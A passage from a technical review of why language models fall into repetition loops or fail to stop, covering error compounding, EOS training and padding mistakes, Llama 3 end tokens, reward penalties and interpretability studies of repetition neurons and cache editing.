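| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 48.7% | 22.2% |
| Pure sampling | 39.4% | 18.8% |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35.4% | 16.9% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 24.8% | 15.6% |
| Human text | – | 2.7% |

The excess grew almost in proportion to length, so the total error grew faster than length, as the theory allows, but it stayed far below the worst case. At 512 tokens, greedy decoding produced about 1.6 times the error expected without compounding, while the upper limit of *T*²ε is 512 times that error.

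The fine-tuned copy that Arora and colleagues used is a weak substitute for human judgement. It had also learned from ordinary text, so after a sentence had repeated several times, it would probably predict the sentence again, as GPT-2 does. The two models' predictions would then match, and the measured error would be small where a person would object most. The copy had also had extra training on Wikipedia, so part of the error may come from differences in subject and style.

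Training clearly affects repetition, since unlikelihood training reduced it while the decoding rule stayed the same. Arora and colleagues therefore went too far in arguing that their results rule out the model and its training as the cause of degenerate output. They based this on the fact that the decoding rule doesn't change a model's error on human text. The link between excess error and repetition doesn't show which causes the other, since a loop that starts for another reason would also take the model into unfamiliar text.

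The two studies can be reconciled. Under pure sampling, a model predicts somewhat worse when continuing its own text, but the effect on quality is small over about a hundred words. Greedy decoding and beam search produce text that is less like human text, and Arora and colleagues found the most repetition with those methods.

### What accurate imitation guarantees

Although training scores one token at a time, its objective also concerns whole texts. He and colleagues point out that minimising the usual loss is the same as minimising

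*D* = average over human texts of log(P_human(text) / P_model(text))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for a perfect model. It is the sum of the divergences at each token, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. A divergence of 0.01 nats a token means the model's perplexity on human text is about 1 per cent above the lowest possible.

A small *D* limits how differently the model can behave. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, apply a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, to language models. For any event that depends on the text, such as running past *N* tokens or ending in a loop, it gives

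|P_model(event) − P_human(event)| ≤ √(*D*/2)

If people never produce the event, a related argument gives a tighter limit of 1 − e^(−*D*) on the model's probability of producing it. The table shows both limits at 0.01 nats per token.

| Length of human text | *D* | Largest difference for any event | Highest chance of something people never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.1 | 0.22 | 9.5% |
| 100 tokens | 1 | 0.71 | 63% |
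| 1,000 tokens | 10 | No limit | 99.995% |

At 1,000 tokens the first formula gives 2.24, which is useless because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Guaranteeing a difference below one percentage point at that length would require a divergence below 0.0000002 nats per token.

The figures in the last column reflect a possible failure, not just a weakness of the proof. Consider a model that copies human writers perfectly, except that at each step it has about a 1 per cent chance of starting a phrase that no person would write and repeating it until the token budget runs out. It would score very well on human text, because it would give every token 99 per cent of its true probability. Yet nearly all of its attempts at a 1,000-token text would end in a loop. Braverman and colleagues describe a similar model, which has a one in *T* chance of switching permanently to random words. If that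 chance applies at every step, the model switches before reaching *T* tokens in about 63 per cent of texts.

The divergence builds up only over tokens that people write, so the guarantee is stronger when human texts are short. If human answers average 20 tokens, *D* is 0.2. Assuming that people never write more than a million tokens, a model trained on these answers can run past that length at most 18 per cent of the time. The same limit would apply to a thousand tokens or a billion, as long as people never exceed that length.

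These guarantees also require pure sampling and prompts like those in the human data. Most deployed systems change the distribution before they draw from it. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, a temperature of 0.5 introduces a divergence of 0.13 nats a token even if the model is perfect. If that repeats at every step, Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit after 15 tokens. Greedy decoding and truncation give some human continuations a probability of zero, which makes *D* infinite, so the inequality doesn't rule out the perfect copy that writes "ha" forever under greedy decoding.

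### Drift towards disorder

The limits describe the worst case, so Braverman and colleagues also measured what happens in practice. They generated text from models by pure sampling and tracked the entropy of the next word, a measure of the model's uncertainty about it. They converted the entropy into an effective number of plausible next words. If a model imitated human text perfectly, this number would stay at the level of human text.

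GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on *New York Times* articles, but by the 700th word of its own text the corresponding figure was 61.2. The figure also rose for the other three models, with the smallest increase from 28.1 to 34.7. Pure sampling thus moved the text away from loops and towards disorder, as Holtzman and colleagues also saw in shorter passages.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with self-recovery. The test by He and colleagues measured how much worse a model writes after its own text than after human text. A model that correctly predicts how disordered text continues could do well on that test while its output becomes less and less predictable.

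Braverman and colleagues corrected the drift by looking one step ahead. Their method adjusts each candidate word's probability according to how uncertain the model would be about the word after it. A single number, fitted to human text, sets the strength of the adjustment. They proved that this brings the average one-step-ahead uncertainty into line with human text without making the model worse at predicting that text. In a small recurrent network, it lowered the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points.

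The correction may also shorten the generated text. Given the start of a standard corporate disclaimer, an uncorrected transformer listed dozens of risks to a company's results, including "arrogance and complacency among financial analysts". The corrected version usually finished sooner. But Braverman and colleagues had picked their prompts because the original model wrote unusually long texts from them, so a fresh sample from it would probably have been shorter too.

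### When errors need not grow with length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the square of the length is not inevitable. Earlier analyses counted the share of steps on which a learner disagrees with the expert. Training on log-probabilities, as language models do, allows a limit on the error over a whole text:

(whole-text error)² ≤ 2 log(*M*/δ) / *n*

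Here *n* is the number of example texts, *M* is the number of different models that training could choose between, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. The error is the Hellinger distance, which is at least as large as the difference in probability for any event. If log(*M*/δ) is 1,000 and there are a million examples, the model's chance of running past *N* tokens differs from the human rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. The length of the texts doesn't appear in the formula.

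If an expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the learner and the expert write the same text until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is writing, so records of the expert are enough to estimate it. If every failed text has the same fixed loss, the average loss is at most that loss times the chance of any disagreement.

This fits the earlier table, where the error per token was fixed and the total grew with length. In the formula from Foster and colleagues, the number of example texts is fixed. Longer texts contain more tokens to learn from, so the error per token can fall as length grows.

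The result depends on three assumptions. Training must be able to choose a model that matches the expert exactly, which nobody can verify for human writing. The number of possible models must not grow with length, which is plausible for transformers because they use the same parameters at every position. Finally, the total penalty for a failure must stay fixed. That is reasonable if an answer is either right or wrong, but a text that fails to stop wastes more computation with every token.

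Even then, the formula may be too loose to help. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has log *M* of about 11 billion, so the formula gives no useful limit until there are more than 11 billion training texts. Finer measures of a model's complexity can give better limits. The learner also has to sample, because human writers vary their choices. The result doesn't cover greedy decoding, which replaces the learned distribution with a different one.

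In experiments by Foster and colleagues, networks learned from expert networks of the same design. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer tasks did not noticeably increase the learner's shortfall relative to the expert. The shortfall did grow with length in a language task, where a transformer received a string of brackets and had to close all the open ones in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which had to become more complex to handle longer strings. Human writing may well become more complex with length too, since finishing a longer document correctly means keeping track of more unresolved points.

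The guarantee also weakens if no available model matches the expert. When the remaining mismatch is a fixed error rate per step, the performance gap between the model and the expert can again grow with length. The gap stays independent of length only if the mismatch over whole texts meets a stricter condition.

Foster and colleagues also constructed a case where asking the expert helps for another reason. The expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but the right correction afterwards is easy to learn. Behaviour cloning needs many examples because it has to imitate that first action, whereas DAgger quickly learns the correction. Loops might be similar, since recognising that a text has started to repeat itself is probably much easier than writing like a person.

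### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Later language models do much longer tasks, which makes small error rates matter more. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this compounding in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy on single steps can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

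Sinha and colleagues also found that errors are not independent, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models became more likely to make a mistake when the record of earlier turns contained their own mistakes. The experiments gave models both the plan and the knowledge they needed, to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. The length of the record did not fully explain the effect, and larger models showed it too.

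Earlier work by He and colleagues found that a model recovers from shuffled words, so the kind of error probably matters. A record of wrong answers has a clearer pattern to copy than shuffled words do. Imitating human text well might even make the problem worse, because a human-written page with several wrong sums is more likely than other pages to contain another. A model that has learned this should assign a higher probability to further mistakes after seeing some. That would help explain why size alone did not remove the effect, although Sinha and colleagues did not establish the cause. Loops reinforce themselves in a similar way, with each copy making the next one more likely.

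Thinking before answering reduced self-conditioning and let models carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. It works by having the model write a long chain of text first, which also gives loops more chances to start.

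## 2020–2026: stop tokens in fine-tuned and chat models

Base models learn to end text where documents end, so developers have to train chat models separately to stop at the end of an answer. The success of this training can depend on small details, such as which token they use to pad the shorter examples in a batch.

### Why a base model goes on after the answer

Suppose a quiz page has a 5 per cent chance of ending after each answer. A base model that has learned this perfectly gives EOS a probability of 0.05 after an answer such as "Paris". It then writes another 19 questions and answers on average under pure sampling, and doesn't stop after any answer under greedy decoding.

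Nothing in a base model's prompt indicates that the user wants one answer. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the base version of Llama 2 completes any text it receives. Hugging Face, which hosts the model files, says in its guide *Welcome Llama 3* that the base versions of Llama 3 have no prompt format.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) gave a 1-billion-parameter base model a Reddit post by someone with feelings for a friend, followed by "TL;DR:" to ask for a summary. The model repeated the post's title and began an answer to it, as if continuing the Reddit page. The answer kept returning to the phrase "in a relationship with someone who is not a good fit for you" until it reached the length limit.

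Putting worked examples in the prompt shows a base model what the user wants, but can make it more likely to keep writing after it has completed the answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) filled their base models' prompts with Reddit posts and good summaries, followed by the new post. The natural continuation is a summary and then another post.

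### Stop strings

Operators can handle this outside the model by choosing a stop string, such as a line break followed by "Question:". After each new token, the software checks whether the output contains the string. If it does, the software stops generation and usually removes the string. In the quiz example, the user sees only "Paris". Stiennon and colleagues' prompts had a row of equals signs before the new post, which would make a convenient stop string.

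Software for running models still supports this method. Modular, which makes such software, documents checks for a single end token, a particular sequence of tokens, and a stop string in the decoded text. Checking the text is useful because different tokens can produce the same characters.

A stop string such as "Question:" fails if the model writes "Q:" instead, and it cuts off a good answer that contains the string. It also can't end a loop that never produces it, so operators still need a token limit. A custom stop string can make the model run on if the software checks only for that string and not for the model's normal end token.

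### How fine-tuning teaches a model to stop

In fine-tuning, the EOS that ends each example answer counts towards the training loss. If the model gives EOS a probability of 0.05 after a complete answer, that token adds 3.0 to the loss, compared with 0.05 at a probability of 0.95. Training therefore pushes the model to stop where an answer ends.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 116,722 Reddit posts with summaries of at most 53 tokens. At least one in 54 tokens in these summaries was therefore an EOS, compared with about one in a thousand in documents of a thousand tokens. After this training, the 1-billion-parameter model summarised the same Reddit post in one sentence and stopped.

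After fine-tuning, the model still imitates people, but now they are people answering requests, and it can also pick up how long their answers tend to be. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, cites a finding by Yue and colleagues that models fine-tuned on long captions often continue after they have described everything relevant.

### How padding can remove the lesson

A common mistake in preparing the data prevents fine-tuning from teaching the model to produce EOS at all. Training software processes examples in batches and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all the examples in a batch have the same length. Padding carries no information, so the software leaves it out of the loss.

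Many developers use EOS as the padding token, which avoids adding a new token to the vocabulary. If the training software then excludes every copy of that token from the loss as padding, it also excludes the real EOS at the end of the answer. The table shows which tokens count towards the loss for the answer "Paris."

| Token the model should predict | With a separate padding token | With EOS as padding |
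|---|---|---|
| Paris | Counts | Counts |
| . | Counts | Counts |
| EOS | Counts | Ignored |
| Padding | Ignored | Ignored |
| Padding | Ignored | Ignored |

The EOS of the longest example in the batch is also excluded from the loss, even though that example needs no padding. Every token that still counts toward the loss trains the model to continue, and raising the probability of the correct token takes probability away from the others, including EOS. The model may still stop sometimes because of what it learned as a base model, but fine-tuning has not trained it to stop at the end of an answer. Huang and colleagues advise against using EOS as padding because the resulting models often keep generating summary text without stopping.

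Some guides still recommend setting the padding token to EOS. Sabr Research's *Fixing EOS Token Errors* addresses fine-tuned models that answer a question, then invent another question from the user and answer that too. It correctly attributes this to training data that didn't teach the model to produce the end token, but includes the padding change in its fix.

That setting is safe if the software locates padding from the known length of each example, because the EOS that ends the answer then stays in the loss. It is also safe if answers end with a different token from the one used for padding. It does no harm during generation, when no loss is calculated. A developer can check for the problem by looking at one prepared batch and confirming that the loss includes the last token of each answer.

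A separate padding token avoids the issue, and Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation lists one.

### Llama 3's two end tokens

A model that has learned to stop can still run on if the software checks for a different token. Llama 2 used a single EOS token to close messages. Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, has an end-of-text token and a separate end-of-turn token. According to Meta's Llama 3.1 documentation, only base models generate the end-of-text token. The chat versions end their replies with the end-of-turn token, or with a third token when they need the result of a tool such as a search engine.

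Soon users reported chat models that would not stop. In the Hugging Face thread *Not stopping after first generation*, Techinix posted an output in which the model answered correctly and produced the end-of-turn token. The software did not treat that token as a stop, so generation continued. The model opened another assistant message and apologised for a mistake that nobody had pointed out. It then wrote a long series of short messages, including "Waiting..." and "It seems we've reached a stalemate!", each followed by the end-of-turn token.

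This model had learned when to stop and produced an end-of-turn token after every message. It kept generating text because more messages follow that token in its training conversations. Another user in the thread fixed the problem by giving the software a list of both end tokens.

The user omarkilani, signing for the AI hosting company Groq, asked for both tokens to be included in the model's configuration file. Someone else in that thread confirmed that output ran to the token limit without this change. After the maintainers marked the issue as fixed, one user still had the problem and solved it by loading the tokenizer of a different Llama 3 model.

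In its launch guide, Hugging Face told users to stop generation at either token. But the guide's example command for terminal chat misspelled the end-of-turn token, with "eod" instead of "eot", so anyone who copied it would have set the software to stop at a token that wasn't on Meta's list.

Model files can contain several settings that name an end token. According to the documentation for Forgather, a software project, only one of them determines where Hugging Face's standard generation function stops. For the chat versions of Llama 3, this setting now contains all three end tokens. Meta kept the separate end-of-text and end-of-turn tokens in Llama 4.

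### Learning the length instead of the ending

Even when a model learns to produce EOS, it may learn to stop at the usual length instead of when the task is complete. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) by training some networks with EOS and others without it, then giving them longer sequences than any they had seen.

In one task, the networks had to continue strings containing two types of bracket and close each bracket with the right type. In another, called SCAN, they turned commands into actions, such as "walk left twice" into "turn left, walk, turn left, walk". To test content separately from stopping, Newman and colleagues blocked EOS during generation and cut each SCAN output at the best length. The bracket scores in the table measure how often a network strongly favoured the correct closing bracket, and the SCAN scores measure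 how often the whole output was correct.

| Task and network | Training length | Test length | Trained with EOS | Trained without EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets up to 4 deep, LSTM | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 60% | 86% |
| Brackets up to 6 deep, LSTM | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 68% | 98% |
| Brackets up to 8 deep, LSTM | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 68% | 96% |
| SCAN, LSTM | Up to 22 | Up to 48 | 18% | 61% |
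| SCAN, transformer | Up to 22 | Up to 48 | 53% | 58% |

Newman and colleagues found from the hidden states of the bracket networks that those trained with EOS tracked their position in the sequence more closely than those trained without it. Beyond the length of the longest training sequence, this tracking broke down and the networks made more mistakes. On SCAN, the LSTM's hidden state got stuck once EOS became the most probable token. When EOS was blocked, the LSTM tended to repeat its last action or produce unrelated ones. Forcing a model to continue past the point where it would have stopped can therefore cause repetition.

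Newman and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained without EOS is not usable by itself, because something has to decide when to stop. In the bracket task, a string can end whenever every bracket is closed, and they trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's hidden state whether the string could end at that point. On the longer strings, the classifier was right 92 to 100 per cent of the time for networks trained without EOS, and 90 to 97 per cent for those trained with it. The networks trained without EOS had therefore learned where a string could end without any training on endings.

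It is unclear how far this applies to human language, where the end of an answer is much harder to define than the point where all brackets are closed. In a German–English translation test, leaving out EOS changed scores on longer sentences by between −0.22 and +1.32 BLEU points, with no consistent benefit. Newman and colleagues suggest that ordinary sentences contain other clues to length, which the networks can learn even without EOS.

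### Rewards for finishing

Example answers always end, so fine-tuning on them never shows a model that an unfinished answer is worse than a finished one. Reinforcement learning can teach this because it scores answers the model writes itself, which may be unfinished.

Stiennon and colleagues used this method at OpenAI to train models to summarise Reddit posts. People compared pairs of summaries, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which they would prefer. The team then trained the summariser to raise its score from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version it started from. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only been fine-tuned on human summaries.

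An attempt ended when the summariser produced EOS, and the reward model scored only whole summaries. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced this work with other models, explain that a summary without an EOS has no valid score, because their reward model learned to give a meaningful score only at EOS. Its scores at other tokens were almost always negative. In one example, the score was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at EOS.

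They solved this by generating 53 tokens for each summary, discarding everything after the first EOS, and giving a fixed score of −1 to any summary without one. They suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did the same, because that team's released model always ended its summaries with EOS within the limit. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the same method with a penalty of −10. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, recommends scoring answers only at EOS and penalising those that run too long.

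The size of the penalty for unfinished summaries determines how often a model can fail to stop and still raise its average score. Suppose a model always finishes and has an average score of 2, and writing longer summaries would raise the average for finished ones to 2.5 but leave some unfinished. With a penalty of −1, the longer summaries score higher on average as long as fewer than 14 per cent of them are unfinished. With a penalty of −10, the limit is 4 per cent.

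A penalty of −1 could even reward a model for never producing EOS if most finished summaries scored below −1. For the Reddit post about the friend, the fine-tuned model's finished summary scored −3.42, and the human-written one scored −1.66. But these scores come from a single post, and the summary from the model trained with rewards scored 2.87.

Training with rewards also can't easily repair a model that almost never produces EOS because of the padding mistake, since it can only reinforce endings that the model produces. If EOS has a probability of one in a million at each token, a million attempts of 53 tokens each would contain only about 53 endings.

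Unlike imitation, the penalty for not finishing doesn't depend on how often people leave a summary unfinished. But it applies at a fixed limit, here 53 tokens, and gives little guidance on where below that limit a summary should end. That depends on the reward model, which can favour longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues' models learned to write longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred them by about 5 percentage points. Developers later faced the same trade-off in rewards for long chains of reasoning.

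### Failures in deployed systems

Loops still occur in practical systems, including ones whose output has a well-defined end. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested models that transcribe images of documents, a task in which the output should stop at the end of the page. They used 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese and counted an output as degenerate if it both reached the token limit and contained repeated text.

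They fine-tuned five models on page images with correct transcriptions, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. For each pair, DPO compares the model with a fixed copy from before this training:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P_new(better) / P_old(better)) − log(P_new(worse) / P_old(worse))])

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), and β sets the strength of the comparison. The loss falls as the model makes the better output more likely relative to the worse one.

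Cardoso and colleagues built the pairs from 23,726 documents, each with a correct transcription and outputs from four models. This gave 237,260 possible pairs, of which they kept 49,170. Where possible, they kept loops as the worse output in a pair, so the training data marked loops as mistakes.

| Model | Degenerate outputs before training | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
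| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |

Fine-tuning on correct transcriptions that all ended properly was not enough to prevent loops in every model. It reduced loops in four models but increased the number of pages with loops from 3 to 16 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Gemma-3-4B looped on 52 per cent of pages after fine-tuning with LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small number of added parameters.

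Adding DPO reduced loops in all five models, from 117 outputs to 35. Most of that drop came from Gemma, and some of the individual differences are only a few pages. olmOCR improved from 5 looping pages to 2, and the best rate, 0.20 per cent, represents one page. The experiment did not test DPO without loops among the worse outputs, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from including them.

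A few loops can add a lot of computing time, because each one runs to the token limit while ordinary pages end much sooner. Cardoso and colleagues found that one degenerate request could nearly double the computing time for a group of requests, because it holds memory that other requests could use.

Public chat services have the problem too. Arena, a website where people compare AI models, had a help page in March 2026 on "infinite generation", in which a model keeps producing output without completing its response. Arena attributed this to a "known bug" but didn't identify it, so the cause could be in the models or in the website's software. It advised users to press the stop button, refresh the page or, if nothing else worked, start a new chat.

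Individual users describe similar failures, though their anecdotes can't show how common the problem is. In *Model endless repeating the same statement*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run, sometimes got stuck repeating itself and used up many tokens. It sometimes recovered and gave a good answer, but other times gave none. The user saw this with three hosting companies, so a faulty stop setting at any one of them is a less likely explanation.

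## 2022–2026: the internal mechanisms that sustain repetition

From 2022, researchers looked inside transformers for the parts that copy earlier text, then tried to switch them off. With suitable controls, these experiments can test explanations of repetition more directly than measurements of the output can.

### Attention and induction heads

An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and compares it with another list, called a key, for each token so far. It uses softmax to turn these comparisons into weights, then outputs a weighted average of a third set of lists, the tokens' values.

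*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, described induction heads, which are attention heads that copy from earlier text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later reaches "A" again. A head in an earlier layer has already stored, at the position of B, the information that the previous token was A. The induction head uses this information to attend to B and make it more likely to come next.

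An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. This lets a model repeat even a name it never saw in training, but it can also sustain a loop while the head works correctly at every step. If the text is "A B C A", the head predicts B. Once the decoding rule picks B, the head finds the earlier B and predicts C. Once C is picked, it finds the earlier C and predicts A.

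Extra copies can also strengthen the prediction by increasing the total attention on matching positions. If each matching position scores 5 and each of 1,000 other tokens scores 0, one match gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 1,000) of the attention, or about 13 per cent. Two matches together get 23 per cent, and ten get 60 per cent. This effect doesn't depend on which tokens are repeated, so it could help explain why self-reinforcement appears even in random strings.

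### Different activity behind the same loop

Copying may not be the only mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two ways of getting the same loop from Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the main experiment, they cut 16,000 sentences to their first 50 characters and had the 1.4-billion-parameter model continue them with greedy decoding. About 82 per cent led to repetition. They then made a second set of prompts, each containing only the repeated phrase written twice, and these produced the same loops.

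After ordinary text, the model gave the looping tokens high probabilities from the start. When the prompt was the phrase alone, the probabilities began much lower and rose sharply around the second repetition. Some of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because Mahaut and Franzon chose ordinary prompts that led to the phrase under greedy decoding. In the phrase-only prompts, no earlier text made the first copy likely.

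They also estimated which tokens each attention head made more likely. Two heads promoted the loop both after ordinary text and with the bare phrase, but after ordinary text they reached full strength only at the second repetition, when there were enough copies to imitate. Something else may therefore start the loop before copying takes over. Most heads promoted the loop somewhat after ordinary text, but with the bare phrase most had little effect and a few made the loop less likely.

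Under top-p sampling, when the prompt already contained several copies, loops from the bare phrase stayed close to the greedy version even at high *p*. Loops from ordinary text changed their wording more, though they often continued to repeat.

Mahaut and Franzon measured which heads favoured the loop but did not disable any, so their results do not show whether the loop would have continued without those heads. The results are consistent with several mechanisms, and distinguishing between them would require intervening on the heads.

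### Repetition neurons and features

Each transformer layer also contains a feed-forward network made up of units called neurons. For *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. They counted a text as repetitive if the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They identified neurons associated with repetition and changed those neurons' activity to control the probability of repeated tokens.

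One neuron can respond to many unrelated things, so Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, worked with features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a model's activity as a sum of a few patterns chosen from thousands:

activity ≈ constant + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ

Each *d*ᵢ is the pattern for one feature, and *f*ᵢ is its current strength. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature by adding or subtracting its pattern while the model writes.

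Yao and colleagues looked for layers that made the model prefer "Jack" to "Jackson" after "He hit Jack Jack Jack". They then strengthened the features in those layers one at a time and measured how much of the output consisted of tokens used more than once. They classified a feature as a repetition feature if this score reached 0.4. The table gives the scores for one layer of each model on questions that asked for lists.

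| Model and layer | Unchanged | Repetition features strengthened | Other features strengthened | Repetition features weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The increases follow largely from how Yao and colleagues sorted the features. They chose the repetition features because strengthening them raised this score, and the comparison features were ones that had not raised it enough. The decreases are better evidence because weakening a feature played no part in the selection. But they did not weaken a comparison group, so the experiment can't show how much of the decrease depended on the repetition features in particular.

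The score also counts ordinary reuse of words such as "the", so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean fewer loops. On simple factual questions, weakening the features in layer 9 lowered GPT-2 small's score only from 0.18 to 0.17.

Many of the features that recurred across datasets concerned names, times or mathematics. Strengthening a feature for names might make a model write the same name repeatedly, even if that feature has little to do with most loops. The experiment therefore shows that these features can produce repetition, but not that they usually do.

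### Changing one neuron

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted loops in complete answers from four instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models. They asked the models for long lists, such as the 88 official constellations or every episode of the TV series *The Wire*. They distinguished tight loops, which repeated a short phrase exactly, from soft loops, in which the numbering continued but the entries stopped changing. In one list from E2B, the smallest model, entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans".

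To find neurons that might sustain a loop, the researchers estimated how much zeroing each neuron's output would change the probability of the looping token. They then edited promising neurons and generated new answers. The most effective single edit in E2B multiplied the output weights of neuron 3,513 in layer 10 by −1, which reversed its effect on the rest of the network. This reduced the number of loops in 128 answers from 13 to 0, whereas zeroing the three neurons in that layer that most favoured the loop left 4.

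Lazaridis and colleagues had chosen the edit using the same prompts and random seeds, so they tested it on 96 answers with new seeds and six new prompts. The one-neuron edit reduced the number of loops only from 6 to 4, removing five but causing three new ones. The number of answers that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81.

They obtained better results with a different edit for each model. In E2B, they softened the reversal and tripled the output of a neuron in layer 12. They zeroed 3 neurons in E4B and 1,062 in the 31-billion-parameter model. The 26-billion-parameter model sends each token to a few of its many small networks, called experts. They disabled three experts in that model. For comparison, they made five random edits of the same type and size in each model.

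| Model | Loops on selection prompts, of 128 | Loops on new test, of 96 | Average with random edits, of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | 14.6 |
| 26B | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | 5.6 |
| 31B | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | 8.6 |

In the new test, the total number of looping answers fell from 46 to 12 out of 384. The chosen edits reduced loops clearly more than random edits did in E4B and 31B, but not in 26B. Random edits also lowered the average number of loops in every model, so part of the improvement may come from chance or from any small disturbance to the network.

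All the loops in the new test came from four prompts that reworded earlier ones. The two entirely new prompts, for US states and chemical elements, never produced loops, even in the unedited models. The test therefore provides evidence that the edits work on a few known problem prompts, but little evidence about other tasks.

If editing part of a model stops a loop, that loop depended on the part under those conditions, but the part isn't necessarily a general cause of loops. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated their neuron ranking on other loops from the same prompt, the top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10 per cent on average in E4B and 20 per cent in 31B. In E2B, the signal for the looping token was strongest in layers 13 to 15, but the edits worked better in layers 10 and 12. Changing an earlier layer may keep the text from entering the loop at all.

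The approach also had some success in Qwen3.5-4B, a model from a different family. Reversing 100 neurons reduced the number of loops on 400 separate prompts from 74 to 42, removing 56 and introducing 24 new ones. By a different detector's count, the edit removed repetition from 111 of 181 looping answers, but 54 of those 111 still ran to the token limit.

### Loops that turned into endless self-correction

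The main tests limited answers to 1,536 tokens. Lazaridis and colleagues then allowed answers of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens on three difficult prompts, with the models reasoning before they answered. The two smaller models nearly always finished, but the larger ones often did not, and the edits mostly changed how they failed. Each row covers 48 answers.

| Model | Tight or soft loop | Endless self-correction | Ended naturally |
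|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

Both edited models had fewer loops but also ended naturally less often. The differences in natural endings are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the edits helped the larger models finish. In one answer, the 31B model repeatedly returned to the title of an episode of *The Wire*, wrote "I am looping", and then started again.

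Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the models could not recall a fact they needed. If a model can't recall an episode's title, suppressing exact repetition won't supply it, so the model may keep proposing and rejecting titles. They say their results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. A direct test would be to put the missing titles in the prompt and check whether the self-correction stops.

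Disabling experts in the 26B model that were active during long self-correction removed the late tight loops. However, it caused new loops in five of eight attempts to list the original Pokémon, a prompt on which the unedited model had not looped. Some of the same experts seem to support ordinary checking.

### Deleting the repeated text from memory

Other researchers changed the model's stored context instead of its weights. A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. During a loop, the cache fills with keys and values from copies of the same phrase.

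Some systems save memory by discarding tokens that receive little attention, which can make repetition worse. In a loop, the repeated tokens receive most of the attention, so these systems may keep them and discard the varied text that could help the model stop repeating itself.

In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proposed deleting repeated text from the model's cache. LoopGuard checks the latest 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and a run of very confident predictions. If at least two of these signs appear and there is further evidence that the repetition is persistent, it removes the repeated ending from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, which usually hold the instructions, and a sparse sample of the other text. If the loop soon returns, it keeps even less of the recent text.

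The tests used greedy decoding on two kinds of prompt designed to cause loops. In one, the model had to extract structured data from long news articles. In the other, it had to draft, correct and expand a text, then repeat the process. A run counted as a loop if its output had little variety and came close to the 2,500-token limit.

| Model | Prompt | Loops with full cache | Loops with LoopGuard |
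|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Structured data | 100% | 1.3% |
| Llama3.2-1B | Structured data | 100% | 1.7% |
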